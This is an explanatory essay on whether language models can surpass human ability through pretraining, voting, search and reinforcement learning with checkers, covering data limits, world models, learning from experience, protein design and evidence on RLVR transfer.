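A 2023 version of the argument uses IQ as a rough stand-in for ability. Even if a network had enough capacity to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, if that number means anything, pretraining on the internet would not make it do so, because very little of the text comes from people with an IQ near 160 and none comes from people above 200. The network would use its spare capacity to simulate ordinary people more accurately. It might write in a single pass what took a group of people weeks to draft and edit. That would be valuable, but the network would be producing the same kind of text faster.

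Developers could ask the network to write as someone cleverer than any of its sources. On this argument, that might work up to an IQ of perhaps 240, beyond which extrapolation becomes guesswork, much as screenwriters tend to write unconvincing geniuses. To continue, developers would have to let the improved model write a new internet and train its successor on that. Suppose a model k times as capable needs k times as much text, and each page takes k times as much compute to generate. The total compute for generating the text then grows with k². Going from 100 to 240 makes k equal to 2.4, so generating the new internet takes about 5.8 times as much compute as generating one at the old level, and each later step takes still more. The exponents are guesses, but even if they are right, the argument implies that progress above human level would be slow but would not stop.

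### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can be harder than writing it. The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list could pick 101 and 113 and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 11,413 first and must factorise it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to work out how the experiment would turn out, while the scientists who wrote it only had to report what happened.

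*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from mid-2026, gives the example of doctors recording the histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors just write this down, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict such notes well. A model that already understands the subject better than the writers did can therefore still lower its loss.

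That shows what training rewards but not what models achieve. Yudkowsky himself expected GPT models to fail at factorising large numbers. One critic objected to his statement that the training task is harder than being a human, because comparing two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. Nobody could predict the whole web perfectly, but tolerable prediction is possible. The critic accepted the broader point that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. A more practical problem is that notes on a poorly understood disease are a tiny share of the web, so working out the disease would barely reduce a model's overall loss.

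Whether a model can exceed human level by predicting text also depends on the kind of text. When a model completes a case history, it predicts what will happen to the patient, and it can do this better than the doctor. But when it completes an essay by a doctor who misunderstands the disease, an accurate prediction reproduces the misunderstanding. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to play that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. If he is right, a pretrained model may have abilities that don't show when it simply imitates people.

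Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, adds that human brains also learn by predicting, in their case what they will sense next. Learning by prediction clearly doesn't prevent intelligence. But the ceiling argument depends on a difference in what is predicted, because sensory input comes directly from the world, while much of the web records what somebody believed about it.

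### Averaging away other people's errors

For pure imitation, one can prove a ceiling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered k experts who all answer the same range of questions, and a model that imitates the group perfectly. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, the model gives that answer with probability

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

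Writing R for the average score on a test, it follows that

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the perfect imitator never beats the best expert.

Lowering a setting called temperature can make a model more accurate than the individual experts it learned from. At a temperature of 1, the model gives answers in the proportions it learned. Near 0, it almost always gives the answer it learned is most likely, which is like taking a majority vote among the experts. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such experts, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

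Majority voting can't correct errors that everyone shares. If everyone gets the same 30% of questions wrong, a majority of any size is right 70% of the time. If everyone gets the same 20% wrong, and each person independently has an 87.5% chance of getting each of the others right, each person still averages 70% overall. A majority vote of eleven people is then right almost 80% of the time, but adding a million more voters would not raise that above 80%.

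Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They started with about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the written record of the moves. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. None of them received the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network limited to 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data.

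Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many of the blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 network gained nothing because its sources were less varied, and they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same does not seem to be true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

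*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) cites the chess work as a partial refutation of the idea that LLMs can't produce anything more intelligent than their training data. "Partial" seems right, because Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions an expert couldn't.

### Many specialists in one model

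Nobody is an expert in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, but a chatbot can discuss all three competently. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this works by inventing a world of fictional people and places and simulating experts who wrote about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Only about 20 experts knew any given fact, but the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

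People's errors are often not independent, since those who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues therefore gave each expert particular areas of knowledge. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided they wrote mainly about what they knew. Real writing meets this condition better in some subjects than in others. Cryptographers write most of the detailed text on cryptography, but many people write about nutrition without knowing much about it.

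Combining knowledge from different experts was harder. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both could work out where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could alone. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each drawn from a single area, then asked it questions that combined facts from different areas. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and more than 60% when it wrote down the intermediate name first. These answers are new knowledge in the sense that no source contained them, though the sources did contain the facts needed to work them out. The researchers note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

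### More thinking than the writer did

People write much of the web's best text over hours or days, but during pretraining a model has to predict each token of it in a single pass. Once the model can take individual steps of reasoning about as well as people do, its users can let it take far more steps than a person would, or attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed.

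When a model rarely solves a problem, making many attempts helps only if someone can recognise a correct answer. Choosing the most common answer would probably select a wrong one. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding. Search can therefore lead a model to better answers than any in its training data, but mainly on problems where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

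### Reward from a checker

Training can also use the successes. Imitation and reward pull a model in different directions once it is better than its sources. Suppose people answer a kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on their answers. A better-informed model that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93, because it is badly surprised whenever people are wrong. Pretraining would push the better model back towards 70%. RLVR instead maximises

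J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where the model with weights θ produces the answer y to problem x, and r is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The better model now scores 0.95 and the human-like one 0.70. The maximum is 1, whether or not any person could have solved the problem.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started by playing random moves. In each position it searched ahead, and its network was trained to predict the moves chosen by the search and the winner of the game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo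 Zero did but played Go worse.

Carlini sees little fundamental difference between self-play of this kind and the RLVR that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. One practical difference is that every game of Go has a winner, so a program can learn something even from random play, whereas random tokens will practically never make up a valid proof. An LLM therefore needs human text to reach the point where it sometimes succeeds, but that text doesn't determine how far it can improve through practice.

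A checker can miss mistakes, as when a program passes every unit test but still contains a bug. Essays and business plans usually have no automatic check, so the judge is a person or a model that has learned from people's judgements. Human ability then limits the model again, but at the level of what the judges can recognise as good. That can be well above what they could produce, since many readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one. The 2023 argument later included an exception for mathematics and possibly programming, where checking is quick and easy, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support that exception. They don't show how far such gains carry over to work without a checker.

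### The supply of human text

Even without a ceiling on quality, pretraining could stall for lack of text. In June 2024, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gave a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years, which agrees with the paper's median forecast that developers would use up the stock in 2028. The full range was 2026 to 2032, and Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out about a year sooner if developers trained models on considerably more of it than the models' size called for.

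*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a shift at the frontier from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of good text. It concludes, however, that developers have "underutilized rather than exhausted" human text. In its experiments, small models given only a tenth of the text suited to their computing budget learned more of that text's content when a generator produced new training material based closely on it.

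*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on synthetic text, from more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss as models trained only on ordinary pages, with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and model-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. Generating the text with a model larger than about eight billion parameters did not reliably make it better for training. So rephrasing seems to help mainly by making existing information easier to learn from, and not by passing on knowledge from a more capable model.

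These gains run out. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a 123-billion-parameter model generated mathematical text from web documents. The benefit to smaller models levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training models on artificial non-language data, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. This helped when text was scarce and the extra computation wasn't counted. When total computation was equal, training on natural text alone did as well or better, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

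Models trained on the output of earlier models may also gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write, a problem called model collapse. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased text, but mixtures containing model-written textbooks showed patterns that the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic data, while the theory concerns many rounds. Mixing in human text reduces the risk, and a checker can discard bad output before training. Such checking is why synthetic data had already worked well in mathematics, programming and games when Villalobos and colleagues surveyed it, while its value for ordinary language was less clear.

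A model that only reproduces human answers can do no better on average than the best of the people it learned from, and a vote among those people can't correct a mistake they all make. Prediction, search and reward can take an LLM past these limits, but only when they draw on something other than human opinion, such as a proof checker in mathematics. For undiscovered facts about the physical world, Villalobos and colleagues expected that models would eventually have to learn from observation and experiment.

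## Does text leave out knowledge that superintelligence needs?

People know a great deal that they don't write down, such as how a joint feels just before it splits or which customers agree to everything and never pay. A proof checker can take a model beyond what any mathematician has written, but no checker can supply this kind of knowledge. Critics of LLMs make three separate complaints about this gap. They say that text carries too little information about the physical world, that a model trained on text never faces the results of what it does, and that most writing about a job is commentary that leaves out the steps of doing it.

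### A child's eyes and the internet's text

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, makes the first complaint with a piece of arithmetic. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version. LeCun takes a training set of 10 trillion tokens, at about two bytes each, and sets it against what the optic nerves of a four-year-old have carried:

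text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. LeCun concluded that text is too scarce and carries too little information for any system to learn how the world works from it. He was still comparing chatbots with four-year-olds in July 2026, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

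LeCun's figure for text is out of date. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, which would be 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or half the child's total. The figure for the child is even less certain. It assumes that two million fibres each carry 10 bytes per second, or 160 megabits per second in total, but other estimates for the optic nerves range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second. At those rates the child would receive between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, which is between a third of LeCun's figure for text and just under four times that figure.

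The number of bytes is also a poor measure of what anyone can learn from them. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about as many bytes as one who watches a potter, while a page of a physics textbook can summarize centuries of experiments in a few thousand bytes. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a network that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. That may be right, but it is an argument about the kind of data rather than the amount. People born blind receive no visual data and still learn to reason about space, though they can touch things and move around, which a text model cannot.

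### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's more important claim is that LLMs can't predict the consequences of their actions. He wants to build a world model. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with such a model could plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one.

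In 2022 he proposed a method for training one, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts video pixel by pixel must predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, which is impossible and wastes its capacity. JEPA converts the video so far and what comes next into two compact lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Through training, the lists can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf, and still represent the tree.

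The clearest demonstration comes from Meta. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of the design, moved particular objects on command that it had not seen before, according to Transformer. This kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined his company published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that handles images and language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that it was about as good at visual understanding as the best 2-billion-parameter models, an unremarkable result, but needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

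LeCun's own company has not yet added much to this evidence. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said then that it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product. Two papers from LeCun's wider circle had appeared in late May. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes one as a formal proof about JEPA and the other as a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle. In September Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI is less than a year old, so it is too early to say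 it has failed at a project of this size. But the claim that world models will get further than LLMs still rests mostly on LeCun's reasoning and on the research he oversaw at Meta.

Yann LeCun acknowledges that LLMs are becoming really good at writing code and will be useful wherever code helps, but he denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

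### What text teaches about the visible world

Models trained on text can do some spatial and visual tasks, which suggests that text carries more than a little information about the physical world. LLMs that have never received an image can write programs that draw two- and three-dimensional scenes with the objects in sensible places, and other researchers have used such drawings to train vision systems that then worked on real photographs. The taxi and orbit studies are less encouraging. The taxi transformers' routes implied a map with many streets that don't exist, although Beckmann and colleagues later found almost all the real intersections encoded inside one of the models. The transformer trained on planetary orbits did not learn a usable law of gravity.

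In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this visual knowledge. They trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters on text alone, then attached an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers an LLM can process. They then briefly trained each model on pictures with captions and questions. This second round of training was the same for every model, so differences in how well they answered questions about images had to come from the text they were trained on earlier.

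In one experiment, researchers trained 16 three-billion-parameter models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single kind of source, such as law, food, biology or code. The models that did best on spatial tasks, such as counting objects and judging depth, were trained either on code, mathematics or academic papers, or on text full of visual description, such as writing about art or food. When the researchers varied the mixture, adding descriptions of colours, shapes and positions helped only at first, while adding text that involved reasoning helped until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture contained roughly 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, and it averaged 32.7% across 16 benchmarks, against 30.7% for the worst mixture in that search.

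Two points is a small gain, and the models were weak, scoring around 18% on reading charts and text in images, but the pattern across tasks is more informative than the scores. Across 105 of the models, performance on tasks that mainly require seeing detail was almost uncorrelated with performance on tasks that mainly require reasoning about the picture. When Han and colleagues replaced the image encoder with two others, more reasoning text still improved the reasoning tasks in nearly the same way each time, while its effect on seeing detail varied. Removing the perception exercises from the picture training hurt the models' perception most, but removing the reasoning exercises only modestly weakened their reasoning about images, so most of that ability seems to have come from text.

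A model can learn from text how to reason about a scene once an encoder has processed the image. This doesn't show that a model can learn to see by reading, because the encoders had learned from images. Han and colleagues connect the finding to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that large networks trained on text and large networks trained on images come to organise the world in similar ways, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. Researchers can test this with captioned photographs. For each photograph, they find the 20 others that a vision network represents most similarly, and the 20 captions that a language model represents as closest to the photograph's own caption. They then count how many of those captions belong to the 20 photographs. More overlap means the two networks agree better about which things are alike.

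The leading models of 2026 accept images as well as text, and some accept sound and video. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as combining scientific reasoning with control of a computer, so that it can inspect data inside professional software. It is hard to tell whether pictures and video have made such models better at reasoning, because developers disclose little about their training data and don't release matched models trained without images. Han and colleagues tested how text training affects vision, not the reverse. Their results give some reason to expect a modest benefit to reasoning, but this is a guess for models as large as the leading ones.

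### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that LLMs learn what a person would say, not what will happen. If a chatbot advises a shopkeeper to raise prices and the customers leave, its weights don't change. Sutton thinks that knowledge is something a learner can check against events, and that intelligence requires a goal. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. His objections would also apply to a model trained on every video ever made.

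Patel replied that developers already train LLMs to solve mathematical problems, and that this looks like a goal. He also argued that imitating people gives reinforcement learning something to build on. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a proof only requires working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but said that in the history of AI, those who did so became attached to the human knowledge and lost to methods that scaled better.

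The reasoning behind the exception for mathematics also covers anything else where a computer can work out the result, including much of programming. RLVR gives a model a goal and shows it whether it succeeded, so Sutton's complaint about goals applies to pretraining but only partly to the models that companies now sell.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is more hopeful about current methods than Sutton sounded in the interview. Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argue that data from people is running out in the subjects that matter most, and that agents should produce their own by acting over months or years and seeing what happens. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They think today's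 technology, with suitable algorithms, is a strong enough foundation for such agents.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the results of trying a model's answers. Developers often reward an answer because an expert judges it to be good, without anyone trying it out. An expert who only reads a cake recipe can only reward what experts already believe about cakes. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the model can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. They add that a model trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them, and an agent that never tests its ideas would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

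How fast a model can learn this way depends on how quickly it gets the result of each attempt. AlphaProof could check a hundred million proofs because a computer did the checking. If each attempt were instead a week-long laboratory test, a company running 1,000 tests at a time would get 52,000 results a year and need about 1,900 years to reach a hundred million. A model that could learn from less experience would need fewer tests, but current methods need a lot of experience. One person had to log 50 hours of supervised practice before getting a driving licence, while Waymo's driving system, which is not an LLM, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

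By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Their main complaint about LLMs was that they stop learning when their developers release them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complicated than any mind or simulator, partly because it contains so many other minds. They conclude that nobody can teach a system in advance about the particular firm or customer it will deal with. When an interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator and then fix it each time it turned out to differ from the road.

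In-context learning partly answers this, since a user can paste a firm's history into the prompt. But what an employee knows after five years would not fit comfortably in a prompt, and much of it has never been written down. A developer could instead update the weights after every conversation, but this tends to damage what the model already knew. Sutton thinks developers can solve that problem by letting each weight change at its own learned speed and by regularly adding new random units to the network. Javed said, however, that developers could not simply add this method to an existing LLM and would have to train a new model with it from the beginning.

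### Commentary and records

Even the digital half of working life may be missing from the training data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs, the text people have left behind consists of description, commentary and advice. A biography describes what a president did, but predicting its next word well is not practice at being president. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, on chess commentary without any games. His test case is the board game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. He reports that Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it.

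Code is the main exception. A program is text, so public code archives contain the work itself, along with the corrections. According to Reed, this is a large part of why LLMs got good at programming first. It also explains why the networks in Zhang and colleagues' study could learn so much from chess, since they trained on the moves of real games.

Reed argues that algorithms that need less data won't help where there is no relevant data at all. He also argues that developers can't simulate the missing work, using a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers will choose, and that information doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product, so a simulator can't contain it. Even in programming, work is hard to judge from inside a laboratory. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of the software projects behind one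 popular coding test would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept.

Reed's distinction between commentary and records is useful, but he draws it too sharply. Contracts, court filings, medical notes and published accounts are records of work as well as writing about it. Many other records exist in private, as emails, spreadsheets, support calls and revision histories. Commentary also helps models learn from other data. Han and colleagues' models needed only brief training with pictures because they had already learned much of what they needed from text, and a model trained on everything written about negotiation may need far fewer negotiations than one that starts with nothing. A reader of Reed's essay added that the ability to generalise sometimes appears suddenly after long training, so a moderate amount of data from a few easy industries might help more than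 Reed expects.

Reed does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. He expects AI companies to get the missing records by using models throughout the economy, or by running businesses of their own, perhaps with workers wearing cameras and motion sensors. If he is right, access to other people's work and the time that work takes limit training, and this limit would loosen as more firms use the models.

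### Proteins as a test case

Protein design is a useful test because the results are physical. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it can attach to. In November 2026, *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins, including one that some cancers use to evade the immune system, and marked where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code that generated shapes. A specialised program then proposed amino-acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised programs helped choose which candidates to make.

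OpenAI's laboratory partner Onava made and tested 322 of GPT-6's protein designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eighteen of the 35 bound to one target, and only one bound to another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design program, reported higher rates, although these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

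GPT-6.2 did more of the work itself in a second test. It was shown the shape of a small protein attached to its target and had to write a new sequence for that protein. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明* reports that 123 of the resulting proteins bound, and that 38 of those matched the original sequence at only 30% to 50% of positions. For one unpublished shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 places, and both showed signs of binding. These results would be hard to get by copying known proteins. Models from other companies show related abilities. In a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, the latest Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

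The models are still poor at predicting a protein's complete shape from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26 and OpenAI's best internal model 0.38, while the specialised program ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Some biologists suspect that the language models' success comes partly from memorised data, which is hard to tell because OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data it used in training.

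All this counts against the view that a language model can't learn about physical things, but it weakens Reed's argument much less. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters and store its shape as a table of coordinates, and public databases hold enormous numbers of both. Proteins are therefore more like code than like negotiation, because the record of the thing itself is already text. The model also couldn't tell which 35 of the 322 would work. Somebody had to make them, and binding to a target is only an early step towards a safe and effective medicine. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) had already attributed AI's slower major gains in biology than in mathematics or physics to the dependence on real laboratory work.

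### Does work at a computer need physical skill?

The usual definitions of superintelligence concern cognitive work, so a system could meet them without physical skills. LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people and hard for machines, while chess and algebra are hard for people and easy for machines. The paradox is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind chatbots, but it doesn't show that a system has to master movement before it can master law or chemistry. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. Even so, he said in the Sequoia Capital interview that a machine learning from experience "could live entirely on the internet", for instance by routing data and getting better at it.

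Knowing about physical things differs from handling them. An architect doesn't need to be able to lay bricks but must know how brick walls behave under load, and a factory designer must anticipate where the machines will jam. Much of this knowledge is in textbooks and engineering software, and work by Han and colleagues suggests that text conveys more of it than LeCun allows. When the knowledge is missing, the system could ask a person or a laboratory to find out, so a body would be convenient but isn't essential.

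Reading can't settle whether a new alloy will crack after ten years, or whether a particular minister will accept a compromise, because no archive contains the answer. Human experts don't have these answers either, so a system could outperform all of them without knowing the answers, provided it made better use of what is known and chose better experiments. But a developer can't easily reward a model for good judgement about ten-year outcomes without either waiting ten years or trusting somebody's opinion. The developer then has to hope that judgement practised on problems with quick results carries over to problems whose results take years.

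## Does practice on more kinds of task build general ability?

Whether judgement carries over like this depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one task from training on another. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that transfer stays narrow however many kinds of task a model practises. That practice is now largely RLVR. Researchers disagree about how far its effects spread, and even about whether it gives a model new abilities on the tasks it includes.

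### One round of RLVR

In each round of RLVR, the model attempts a problem several times, say eight, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The checker gives each attempt a score r of 1 or 0. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each score with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std(r) is the standard deviation of the eight scores. The training program then moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction

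(1/8) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | x)

where p_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ when given problem x, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Attempts with a positive A become more likely, and attempts with a negative A become less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average, so every A is zero and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, it will need about 125,000 groups of eight to get one success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize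 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that give no signal are the ones for which the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

This happens often on hard tasks. Surge AI, which builds training environments, reports that a 122-billion-parameter model given four tries at each of the company's office tasks earned a reward on only 16.8% of them. Giving partial credit for each requirement the model met raised the share to 82.7%. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models fail to learn even when some of their attempts earn a reward.

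### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If RLVR can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, it may never take the model anywhere new. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of about 92%. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

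Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Its pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

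Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because training doesn't help equally on every problem. If a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the base model's rarest successes, and found a sound derivation for five of the six problems they could judge. This is some evidence against lucky guessing, but six problems is a small sample. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is much harder. In one range of programming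 problems, though, the base model failed on one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Given many attempts, base models can also complete more tasks than their finished versions when acting as agents, even though web text contains few examples of operating software through commands. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open models before and after post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The researchers gave the base models a simple prompt and read their commands leniently. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model completed 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the finished version completed 56%. The finished version was far more consistent, completing 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model completed none of them every time. Across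 three benchmarks, base models gained more from repeated attempts than finished models in 36 of 42 comparisons. Developers don't disclose their full recipes, so stages other than reinforcement learning may have caused part of the loss. The researchers also switched off the finished models' extended reasoning where they could.

Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model on a wide mixture of tasks for much longer than usual, and found that it could then solve problems its base model could not. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues wrote that this improvement appeared on tasks where the base model had done poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged on a grid. They thought such large mixtures made it hard to tell how a model had learned something new, so they built a cleaner test.

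Sun and colleagues took Manufactoria, an old browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, designed new puzzles for it and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen the language in pretraining. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RLVR did not help, as the formula predicts. They then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, which produced a few complete solutions, under 1%. Next, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

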